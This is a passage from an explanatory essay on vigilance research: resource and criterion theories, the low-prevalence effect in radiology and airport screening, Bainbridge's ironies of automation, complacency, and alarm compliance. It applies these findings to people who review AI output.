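Even perfect measurements of the criterion, sensitivity and lapses would not explain why they change. One long-standing explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource. Joel Warm and his colleagues defended this account in an influential 2008 paper, arguing that vigilance is hard work and stressful. The account predicts that performance declines faster on more demanding tasks, such as fast, successive ones, and recovers only after rest.

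Several findings agree with it. People who have just kept a watch rate its mental workload as high, often higher than that of mental arithmetic, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In one study, ratings of fatigue rose by 120% over 40 minutes. Fraulini and colleagues point out that blood flow in the brain rises at the start of a watch and then falls along with performance, more steeply in successive tasks. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider found no decline in performance on a search task that several hundred practice trials had made automatic, but they did find a decline on a task that still required conscious effort.

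But reduced effort could cause the fall in blood flow just as well as result from it. Greater demand has also not always led to a faster decline. Gyles and colleagues recount a 1984 experiment in which people watched pairs of digits. Detections fell over time when the rule for a signal was simple but rose when it was more complicated. A later attempt to reproduce the rise failed. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls depletion the most popular account but criticises it as qualitative and vague, which makes it hard to refute with results like these.

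In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed an alternative, the resource-control account, in which mental capacity stays the same during a watch but people lose control over where it goes, and more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance* (Martínez-Pérez, Baxos and colleagues, 2021) defines mind-wandering as this shift of attention away from the task. If control weakens, other abilities that depend on it should weaken too. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Luna, Tortajada and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern. The result supports the account but doesn't rule out depletion, because a draining resource could impair both vigilance and executive control.

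The two accounts differ more clearly on when attention should lapse. As Buckley (2016) explains, under an overload theory, lapses should be more common when the task is objectively harder. If lapses come from boredom, they should be most common when the work is easy and monotonous. Buckley also describes microsleeps, which are neither overload nor daydreaming. During a microsleep, a person stops responding for half a second to 15 seconds while their eyes partly or fully close.

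People may also withdraw effort because it no longer seems worthwhile, even though they could still perform well. While they watch a quiet screen, they can't attend to anything else, and other activities become more appealing as the watch continues without reward. If this explanation is right, performance should fall faster when something more interesting is within reach, and a good enough reward should restore it without a rest. Mackworth's telephone call did restore it without a rest, but his advance warnings to be attentive did not prevent the decline.

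Angus Craig's 1978 explanation concerns only the criterion. He developed Deese's idea of expectancy into a theory of probability matching, in which people adjust how often they report signals to match how often they think signals occur. They tend to report too many at first and then cut back. Craig examined 30 published studies and found strong support for this pattern.

Matching would make the message reviewer's criterion even stricter than it became after the shift. In 10,000 messages with 100 harmful ones, the reviewer first stops 575 messages, or 5.75 times the number of harmful ones, and after the shift stops 263. If the criterion kept getting stricter until the reviewer stopped only as many messages as were harmful, with d′ still at 2.44, the reviewer would stop 100 messages, of which only about 46 would be harmful. More than half of the harmful messages would get through, although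 the reviewer could tell harmful from harmless messages as well as before.

Matching predicts little decline among people who know from the start how rare signals are. In the network task, people saw malicious readings half the time in practice and were then told to expect fewer, and their criterion did not change. Fraulini and colleagues note that Craig himself regarded matching as a result of poor training, and they doubt it is typical of vigilance tasks. Matching also cannot explain lapses or a true loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single theory will account for the decline, because several causes often act together, in proportions that vary by task.

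### Remedies for each kind of decline

If reviewing drains a resource, reviewers need rest, and shorter shifts should help most where the work is fast or demanding. Changing the reward would do little once the resource is depleted. Mackworth's half-hour rests are consistent with this, but the 30-second breaks in Jenkins's experiment seem too short to restore what five minutes of watching had drained. Their success fits better with the idea that an interruption brings attention back. Ariga and Lleras reported in 2011 that such brief breaks prevent the decline, but Helton and Russell concluded a year later that they may not.

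If reviewers' criterion has become stricter, the remedy is incentives, such as a reward for each harmful item caught, or feedback. Feedback on misses may show reviewers that harmful items are more common than they had thought. But if people match how often they respond to how often signals appear, accurate feedback that harmful items are very rare could make them stricter still. Planted errors avoid this problem by making signals more frequent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later performed better than people trained with rare ones, whatever the signal frequency in the test.

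When reviewers miss items because their attention lapses, an interruption such as a call, a change of task or a short pause can bring their attention back to the screen. A second reader also helps. A reviewer who judges well but lapses on one item in five catches 64% of harmful messages. A second reader with the same judgement, who lapses at different moments, would raise the total to about 77%. The second reader would add nothing if both people were attentive and applied the same strict criterion to the same evidence.

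Where sensitivity has fallen, changing the task may help. Corcoran and colleagues (1977) found in a listening experiment that making the sounds louder halfway through the watch increased detections for the rest of it. Slowing the pace should help in tasks where speed reduces sensitivity. For a reviewer working from memory, the simplest change may be to show the refund policy next to each drafted reply, which turns a successive task into a simultaneous one.

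## Inspectors, baggage screeners and radiologists: rare targets at work

In the usual vigilance experiment, people did a simple task they had just learned, and missing a target had no serious consequences. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers including Robert Mackie, Jack Adams and Angus Craig doubted that trained people's performance declines in the same way during real watch duty and inspections.

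Adams's own experiments in the 1960s gave one reason for doubt. He and his associates had people watch displays with 6 to 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection fell little or not at all over several hours. Many real monitoring jobs are more like these displays than like a single clock hand. However, Jerison found in 1963 that watching three displays at once made the decline much worse, so complexity alone does not prevent it.

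Evidence from real workplaces is still scarce. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, a medical research database, but only four were done under real working conditions. The earliest was a 1944 Royal Air Force report. Detections fell after 30 minutes among radar operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft, but the report gives few details and omits the number of participants. In another study, researchers mixed simulated data into the live air traffic that 16 radar operators were watching, and found no decline. The other two were of airport baggage screening and breast screening.

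Simulations with trained people do sometimes show a decline. In 1989 Johnson and McMenemy had soldiers do three hours of simulated sentry duty in a foxhole position while silhouettes of enemy troops popped up in front of them. The soldiers detected the targets more slowly as time passed.

Adams's watchers performed steadily but missed signals throughout. At work, rare targets may be one reason for steady but poor performance.

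### The prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, used a task that resembled baggage screening. Each display was a jumble of overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs on a noisy background, and observers had to decide whether it contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

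*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the rare signals in earlier vigilance experiments were brief. A baggage screener or radiologist examines an image that stays in view until they move on, so a momentary lapse is a poor explanation for the rare targets they miss.

When targets are rare, observers need more evidence before calling something a target, and they stop searching sooner. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading model that treats these changes as shifts in two thresholds. The identification threshold, which rises, is the criterion of signal detection theory applied to an object the observer is looking at. The quitting threshold, which falls, determines how long the observer searches before deciding that nothing is there. In Wolfe's task, people gave correct "no tool" answers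 much faster at 1% prevalence than at 50%.

The two changes produce different kinds of miss. An observer with a strict criterion may look straight at the faint outline of a wrench and dismiss it. One who quits early may never look at that part of the image, so a more lenient criterion would not help. Caruso and colleagues report that studies consistently attribute the effect mainly to the criterion and find little change in sensitivity.

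Some misses may be slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) explains that observers can get into the habit of answering "no" and do so too soon. In some laboratory searches, the prevalence effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, but it persisted in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage.

Feedback can make the effect worse, although it prevented the decline on Mackworth's clock. When targets are rare, feedback after every item mostly confirms that "nothing there" was right, which encourages a stricter criterion. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which novices and experts searched for blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. Both groups became stricter when the cells were rare if they received feedback, but neither group's criterion shifted significantly without it. Reviewers of AI output rarely get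 feedback, so experiments that provide it may overstate how strict these reviewers will become.

Observers' beliefs about prevalence seem to matter more than feedback itself. In an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, people received false feedback that some of their correct "no" answers were misses. They became more willing to answer "yes" and detected more of the rare targets.

The rarity of each kind of target also affects how often observers find it. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who often sees one kind of harmful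 output may therefore still miss another kind that almost never occurs.

### When reporting less is rational

Whether the message reviewer's stricter criterion was an improvement depends on prevalence and on the cost of each error. Signal detection theory can express the criterion as a likelihood ratio, β. This is how many times more likely the evidence at the cut-off would be if the item were harmful than if it were harmless. A reviewer should stop an item when the expected cost of releasing it exceeds the expected cost of stopping it. That gives the cost-minimising criterion:

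β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If both errors are equally bad, β* equals the first bracket. At 50% prevalence that is 1, so the reviewer should stop anything that looks more like a harmful item than a harmless one. At 1% prevalence it is 99, so the reviewer should stop an item only if a harmful item is at least 99 times as likely as a harmless one to look that way.

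The table shows this for the message reviewer from earlier sections, whose sensitivity (d′) is 2.49. It assumes two bell curves of equal spread, so the criterion c equals ln(β)/d′.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | β* | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 20 times | 4.95 | 73% | 3% |
| 1% | 99 times | 1 | 89% | 11% |

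In 10,000 messages with 100 harmful ones, the strictest of these reviewers lets 73 harmful messages through and stops about 10 harmless ones. The most lenient lets only 11 harmful messages through but stops about 1,060 harmless ones. If every error did the same damage, the strict reviewer would be far better, with 83 errors instead of about 1,070. If each harmful message let through did 99 times as much damage as a needless stop, the lenient reviewer would be better, even though harmful messages are just as rare.

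The same reasoning can show how much worse than a false alarm a miss would have to be to justify a reviewer's behaviour. At the start of the shift, the message reviewer's hit and false alarm rates would be right if a miss were about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. After the reviewer's criterion became stricter, the rates would be right if a miss were about 13 times as bad. The prevalence of harmful messages and the damage they do stayed the same during the shift, so at least one of the two criteria must be wrong.

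People adjust only partly for the stakes of finding or missing a target. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones faster and more accurately. When reward favored one target and prevalence favored another, prevalence had the stronger effect. An employer who wants reviewers to flag items readily may therefore need to do more than tell them that misses are serious.

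The formula also assumes that the amount of evidence is fixed. A reviewer who stops searching early saves time but gathers less evidence, which lowers sensitivity. Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of the time saved, which the formula leaves out.

### Known cancers in a working clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists escape the prevalence effect because they are highly trained and know that a missed cancer can kill. They secretly added known cases to the work of a hospital's breast-screening service.

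The researchers chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and gave them fictitious names and dates of birth. Over nine months they slipped these into the normal workflow of 14 radiologists. Each case went to one radiologist, who found out it was a test only when trying to file an abnormal report. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case.

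Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer. The results were:

| Setting | Prevalence | Cancers missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false positives was not. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible, at least to some experts. Time on task cannot explain the additional misses in the clinic either, because the laboratory session lasted about three hours and produced fewer misses.

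The rates imply a criterion (c) of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so readers needed stronger evidence to report cancer when it was rare. They also imply that d′ fell from 1.79 in the laboratory to 1.37 in the clinic, perhaps because radiologists searched less thoroughly in the clinic. But with only 50 cases of each kind, the difference in d′ could easily be chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, radiologists knew they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated rather than more accurate. The researchers could not run both prevalence conditions in the clinic, because a screening day on which half of the women had cancer would be obviously false. Running both in the laboratory would have required radiologists to read thousands of extra normal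 cases.

An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not affect how well radiologists told normal images from abnormal ones. A 2008 reanalysis by the same researchers found changes in the radiologists' confidence that were consistent with a stricter criterion. This supports the idea that rarity mainly changes what experts report, although Evans's clinical result better indicates how many cancers they may miss at work.

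### Fictional threats in real luggage

Detection is harder to measure at airports than in hospitals because real bombs are so rare. One way to test screeners is to send people through security with mock weapons. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Such a test measures misses but doesn't show whether they came from rarity, fatigue or objects that were hard to see.

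Threat image projection checks screeners more regularly. Software inserts an image of a fictional threat into the scan of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The method is standard practice in airport security, and it resembles Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to plant errors in AI output.

Researchers used these fictional threats at an international airport to test whether screeners get worse during long sessions. One group worked for 20 minutes at a time, as usual. The other could work for up to 60 minutes and choose when to take a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the two groups detected similar shares of the threats.

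The study found little evidence of a decline when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but detection fell over time when the rate was high, so the longer sessions were safe only under some conditions. With only 22 screeners, the study could also have missed a small difference between the groups.

Threat image projection changes the task it measures. If the software adds a threat to one bag in 50, the screener works at a prevalence of about 2%, however rare real bombs are. This should make the screener more willing to report a threat, and may help with real threats too. But the measured miss rate may not apply to a checkpoint without inserted threats. Mitroff and Biggs's result also suggests a weakness with new kinds of weapons, which remain extremely rare if they are not in the software's collection.

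Laboratory studies give only limited support for adding targets to reduce the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets inserted short bursts, in which targets were common and observers received feedback, between longer periods without feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect from a more lenient criterion. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding catch trials, which are test cases with a known target, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

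### The British breast-screening trial

In England's breast-screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually going through a batch in the same order. If both become less vigilant towards the end, the last women in the batch get two tired readers. Reversing the order for one reader would give every woman at least one reader who was still fairly fresh, so the pair should find more cancers.

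*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea at 46 screening centres. The 360 readers were radiologists, specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, and the median batch size was 35.

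Reversing the order made no difference. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same one. They recalled 4.14% and 4.17% of women, respectively, for more tests. The result was the same in the 16 centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

In an additional analysis of individual readers, the cancer detection rate hardly changed between the first and fortieth case in a batch, while the share of women a reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Since readers were finding about as many cancers, most of the recalls they stopped making must have been false alarms.

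One objection was that a batch of 40, which takes only 20 to 30 minutes, might be too short for a decline to develop fully. The 2024 paper addressed this by combining batches that a reader had examined less than 20 minutes apart. The resulting sessions included up to 200 women, a number that takes most readers more than two hours. The study also followed the women for three years to find cancers that the readers had missed. The main analysis included 1,069,566 women.

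Readers became faster and recalled fewer women as the session went on:

| Women examined since the last break | Share recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Neither the cancer detection rate nor the share of cancers that readers caught changed significantly. In a programme that screens two million women a year, going from the highest recall rate in the table to the lowest would avoid 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

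These were observational data, since readers chose when to stop, but the researchers could check the obvious alternative explanations. Recalls fell in the same way when readers started at the other end of the batch, which counts against the explanation that women early in a batch differed from those later on. The fall also appeared when the researchers compared sessions of similar length, which counts against the explanation that readers who chose long sessions were quicker and stricter from the start.

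The result is strong evidence against a large decline but does not exclude a small one. The researchers estimated that each additional five women changed the odds of finding a cancer by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 4%, with an interval from a fall of 11% to a rise of 2%.

That range includes the result of a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases, the radiologists' cancer detections fell by 5% and their false positives by 19%. The decline in detections was statistically significant, but the study did not count missed cancers that appeared later. Radiologists may also have put difficult cases aside, which would affect the comparison between early and late cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant decline, but their estimate is similar to the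 Norwegian one.

### Why readers recalled fewer women

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the two thresholds of the prevalence effect also change with time on task, so that readers demand more evidence before recalling a woman and stop searching each image sooner as the session continues. The readers' d′ did not change. Longer breaks partly reset the criterion. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day but 4.7% after shorter breaks.

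The English readers may have missed few additional cancers because they started with a very lenient criterion, recalling women with minimal signs of cancer. When a lenient reader becomes stricter, the first cases they stop recalling are nearly all harmless. The Norwegian readers may have started with a stricter criterion, where the same change misses more cancers, although differences between the two populations make the comparison uncertain.

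English readers recalled 4.7% of women without cancer at the start of the day and 3.5% late in a session. If a reader initially catches 80% of cancers and d′ stays the same, this stricter criterion would reduce the hit rate to about 76%, a relative loss of only 5%. The English data are consistent with either a loss of that size or no loss.

Unlike a double jump on Mackworth's clock, a mammogram stays in view until the reader moves on. The readers were also experts who probably cared about finding cancer. Any of these differences could explain why performance held up, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

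A two-hour session is also different from a long working day. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists working more than ten hours at a stretch. Their preliminary reports had major discrepancies from the final interpretation in 2% of cases during the last two hours and 1% earlier. Another study, of 2.9 million examinations, found more major discrepancies after longer shifts and heavier workloads. These studies covered many types of image and did not isolate missed abnormalities, but they are a good reason not to extend the mammography result to a whole shift.

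### Pacing, training and second readers

Self-pacing is one of the features that might protect experts, and it has some direct support from the airport study. Performance there declined only when bags came quickly, and screeners reported more engagement when they could choose when to stop. The mammography trial provides no comparison because nobody in it had to work at a fixed pace. For a person who reviews AI output, being free to pause may help little if the queue keeps growing or an AI agent is waiting.

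Training does not seem to prevent the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and airport security officers responded to changes in prevalence much as novices did. Training may do more to prevent decline over time. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention experienced closed-circuit television operators whose performance was less prone to decline when they reviewed a test film. But experts also tend to know how common targets usually are in their work, have a reason to care and control their own pace, so their better performance may not come from skill.

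Researchers have tested second readers more thoroughly. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 mammograms that two readers each examined without knowing the other's decision. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, which raised detections by 13% and false positives from 24.4 to 28.7 per thousand women. About 13% of the women they added had cancer, compared with 21% of those the first readers recalled.

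If each reader missed 30% of cancers, as the radiologists did in Evans's clinic, and their misses were unrelated, a second reader would increase detections by 30%. The actual gain is smaller, so either these readers missed fewer than 30% or they tended to miss the same cancers. The prevalence effect could cause this overlap, because both readers rarely see cancer and may adopt similarly strict criteria.

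Programmes can limit the extra false alarms by having someone settle disagreements between readers. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covered 401,682 women in the English programme. Among women who had attended screening before, first readers wanted to recall 3.90% and second readers 3.61%. After arbitration, the recall rate was 3.01%. But whoever arbitrates can also dismiss a cancer that only one reader noticed.

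Putting two people on the same watch is less reliable than collecting two separate judgements. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which teams detected more signals than lone observers, one in which they did not, and one in which they did worse. In a 1969 study by Klinger, a companion improved a watcher's performance only if the companion could see how well the watcher was doing. A second reviewer who only shares the screen may therefore add little.

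## Monitoring reliable machines and hearing false alarms, 1983–2010

In the chemical plants and aircraft of the early 1980s, automatic systems handled much of the routine control while a person watched in case they failed. Unlike a radar operator, who looked for signals that nobody else would find, the operator of an automated plant checked a machine that was usually right and had to notice the few occasions when it was wrong.

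### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over manual control requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. Experienced operators make few adjustments when they change a plant's output by hand, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so a person who has only watched the controls for a long time may perform like a beginner when taking over. Something has probably gone wrong by then, and the plant needs unusual actions.

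As automation improves, the people who must catch its failures get less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She reported a concern that plants at the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly must act on much less information.

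Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work as proof that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. That is too strong, since people watched Broadbent's twenty dials without any decline in performance, and English mammogram readers found about as many cancers late in a two-hour session as at the start. But her next point does not depend on that limit. If an automatic alarm monitors the plant, somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not closely watch a system that has worked well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

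An automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be corrected. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Bainbridge's most serious objection was that engineers install a computer because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check it. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than the operator can, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She argued that when the operator must check the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient. The same difficulty arises with AI agents that produce plans and results faster than people can read them.

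*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies, and the loss of skill it describes takes a long time to develop. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) looked for such a loss over a much shorter period. Participants did three flight-related tasks on a computer, and for some participants, software took over one task for ten minutes before handing it back. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance when people resumed manual control. Ten minutes is too short for a practised skill to fade, so this result does not contradict Bainbridge.

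### Complacency in a flight simulation

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has been reliable so far. Before the 1990s, "complacency" appeared mainly in discussions of pilots and in the coding of aircraft incidents. The manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System defined it as self-satisfaction that could make people less vigilant because they wrongly assumed that all was well. That definition describes a state of mind, and nobody had measured how that state affected performance separately from other influences.

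In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments. Participants completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. In the multi-task version, they used a joystick to keep a target centred, managed fuel by hand and supervised an automatic system that monitored the aircraft's instruments.

The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes this design for 24 adults. Four gauges showed temperatures and pressures, and a pointer shifted away from its normal position 16 times every ten minutes. When the automation detected a shift, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed a shift, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had to spot the fault and press a key. If the participant also missed it, the fault corrected itself after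 ten seconds.

The researchers varied the automation's reliability, meaning the share of faults it detected (its hit rate, in the terms used for reviewers). Reliability stayed constant for half of the participants and alternated every ten minutes for the others.

| Automation | Faults left to the person in each ten minutes | Share of those faults that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability (87.5%) | 2 of 16 | Low |
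| Constant, low reliability (56.25%) | 7 of 16 | Low |
| Variable, alternating between the two | 2 or 7 of 16 | Above 80% after the first 40 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but did in every later period. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues put the start of a substantial difference at about 20 minutes. Both groups had detected most faults when they practised without automation, so those with constant automation were able to detect the kind of faults they later missed. Both groups did about equally well on the other two tasks, tracking and fuel management, so the group with constant automation did not make up for its missed faults there.

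For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. People who had worked with constant automation then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

Neither time on task nor the rarity of faults can explain the difference. Both groups worked for the same length of time, and the variable group had on average more faults to catch than one constant group and fewer than the other. The machine's past behaviour is therefore another possible cause of missed items, alongside time on task, prevalence and false alerts.

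The researchers had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's suggestion that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. They expected changes in reliability to prevent people from settling on one view.

But complacency doesn't easily explain this result, because people in one constant group monitored unreliable automation, which missed seven of every 16 faults, no better than others monitored automation that missed two. One possible reason is that the faults soon disappeared without any warning, so people who weren't looking at the gauges didn't see most of the misses. There were also only about six people at each constant level, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

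Complacency does little harm as long as the machine keeps working. If a person misses both faults that the high-reliability automation leaves, the automation has still corrected 87.5% of all faults. With the low-reliability automation, a person who caught 80% of the remaining faults would raise the total to only 91%. The danger is greatest when the machine fails completely. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could then limit performance even if the automation had been at least 99% reliable, but the experiment did not test reliability that high.

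Planting errors in AI output is one way to make a system's apparent reliability vary, and the variable group's better detection supports doing this. Bainbridge opposed artificially raising a computer's failure rate, arguing that operators would stop trusting the system. The experiment does not resolve that objection, because it did not show whether people remained willing to use the automation. Reviewers who know their employer plants some of the errors might also blame the employer instead of the machine.

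### Complacency as a division of attention

People whose only task was to monitor the instruments detected automation failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. So people checked less when other work needed their attention, not because of reliable automation alone.

The instructions encouraged this by telling participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the instruments were automated, though they also told participants to supervise the automation because it was not completely reliable. Both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions do not explain why one group did better. They do suggest that the poor monitoring was more a decision about where to look than carelessness.

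Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed this view in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They treated complacency as a matter of how people divide their attention when manual tasks compete with an automated one. They argued that complacency overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a decision aid, and that attention is central to both. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice.

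The review found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either, and the bias can affect teams as well as individuals. These findings suggest that employers will not solve the problem by telling reviewers to be careful.

If complacency is a division of attention, however, some reduction in checking is reasonable. A person who watched the gauges constantly would do worse at tracking and fuel, and would usually find that the automation had already corrected the fault. To show that people check too little, a researcher has to know how often they ought to check, which depends on the cost of a missed failure and the value of their other work. (The economics of paying people to check reliable AI raises the same question.)

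The single-task result also suggests that the two reviewers of AI output described earlier face different risks. The developer approves commands while trying to finish a program, much like the participants who had to fly and manage fuel. The person who only reads a message queue has no competing task, although the rarity of problems and time on task may still affect them.

### Compliance and reliance

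The automation in these experiments could fail only by missing a real fault. Most alarm systems can also sound when nothing is wrong, and these false alarms affect people differently from misses. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not checking when it is silent. A pilot with a warning light for carburettor ice, which can make the engine fail, complies by responding when the light comes on and relies on it by not looking for ice while it is off.

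False alarms reduce compliance. People who hear many of them respond more slowly and may eventually stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. A hospital doctor who dismisses a correct drug warning has complied too little. Missed problems reduce reliance, because people who know that the machine misses some have to spend more time looking for themselves. The participants with constant automation relied on it too much.

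A reviewer can be right to distrust a filter's alerts and still trust it when it raises none. Only about 14% of the messages that the filter in the first section flagged were harmful, which gives the reviewer little reason to comply with an alert. But only 20 of the 9,425 messages it passed were harmful, or about 0.2%, so the reviewer has good reason to rely on the absence of one.

Changing the filter's threshold reduces either misses or false alarms and increases the other. If the threshold drops far enough to raise the hit rate from 80% to 90% with the same d′, the filter misses 10 harmful messages instead of 20. But it also flags about 1,130 harmless messages instead of 495, and its positive predictive value falls to about 7%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* points out that rare hazards make this worse, because keeping misses low then produces far more false alarms for every true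 one. It also cites Sorkin and Woods (1985), who showed that a person and an alarm together may do better than the person alone only when the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low.

### Responding as often as alarms prove true

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how much false alarms reduce compliance. They gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Green, yellow and red lights, together with sounds from civilian cockpits, indicated how urgent each alarm was.

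For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share they expected to be true. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all alarms or almost none. Craig had used the majority's behavior, called probability matching, to explain why watchers report fewer signals over time. Here the students matched their responses to the alarm's positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, instead of to the frequency of signals.

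Bliss (1993) reports in a doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, that the alarm's importance and the difficulty of the main task both had small but statistically significant effects on response rates.

Suppose that 10% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 10% of all alarms. Out of 1,000 alarms, 100 are true. The person responds to 100 alarms, of which about 10 are true, and so misses about 90% of the true alarms despite having judged the alarm system's reliability correctly. This example applies the matching pattern to a lower share of true alarms than the experiment tested, which was at least 25%.

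Random matching is also a poor strategy. The table compares it with responding to every alarm or to none, whichever gives more correct decisions. A decision is correct if the person responds to a true alarm or ignores a false one.

| Alarms that are true | True alarms missed by matching | Correct decisions by matching | Correct decisions by the better fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% (respond to all) |
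| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% (either) |
| 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 75% (respond to none) |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 90% (respond to none) |

Different costs for the two errors do not rescue matching. Let v be the share of alarms that are true and r the share that a person responds to at random. If M is the cost of ignoring a true alarm and A the cost of responding to a false one, the expected cost per alarm is:

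(1 − r)·v·M + r·(1 − v)·A

This loss changes in a straight line as r increases, so unless the line is flat, it is lowest when the person responds to every alarm or to none. When 10% of alarms are true, the person should respond to all of them if missing a true alarm is more than nine times as bad as responding to a false one, and to none if it is less. Responding to a random 10% is never better than the better of these two options.

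### When ignoring an alarm is sensible

The calculation changes if people have other evidence. A pilot may be able to check an engine gauge, and a doctor may know that a patient has taken a drug safely for years. They can then respond only to the alarms that the other evidence supports, so a low response rate may reflect good judgement.

Take the same 1,000 alarms and a second person who checks each one against a gauge. The gauge leads this person to respond to 82 of the 100 true alarms and to 18 of the 900 false ones. That makes 100 responses, exactly as many as the random responder made:

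| | Alarms ignored | True alarms missed |
|---|---|---|
| Responds at random | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Checks a gauge first | 900 of 1,000 | 18 of 100 |

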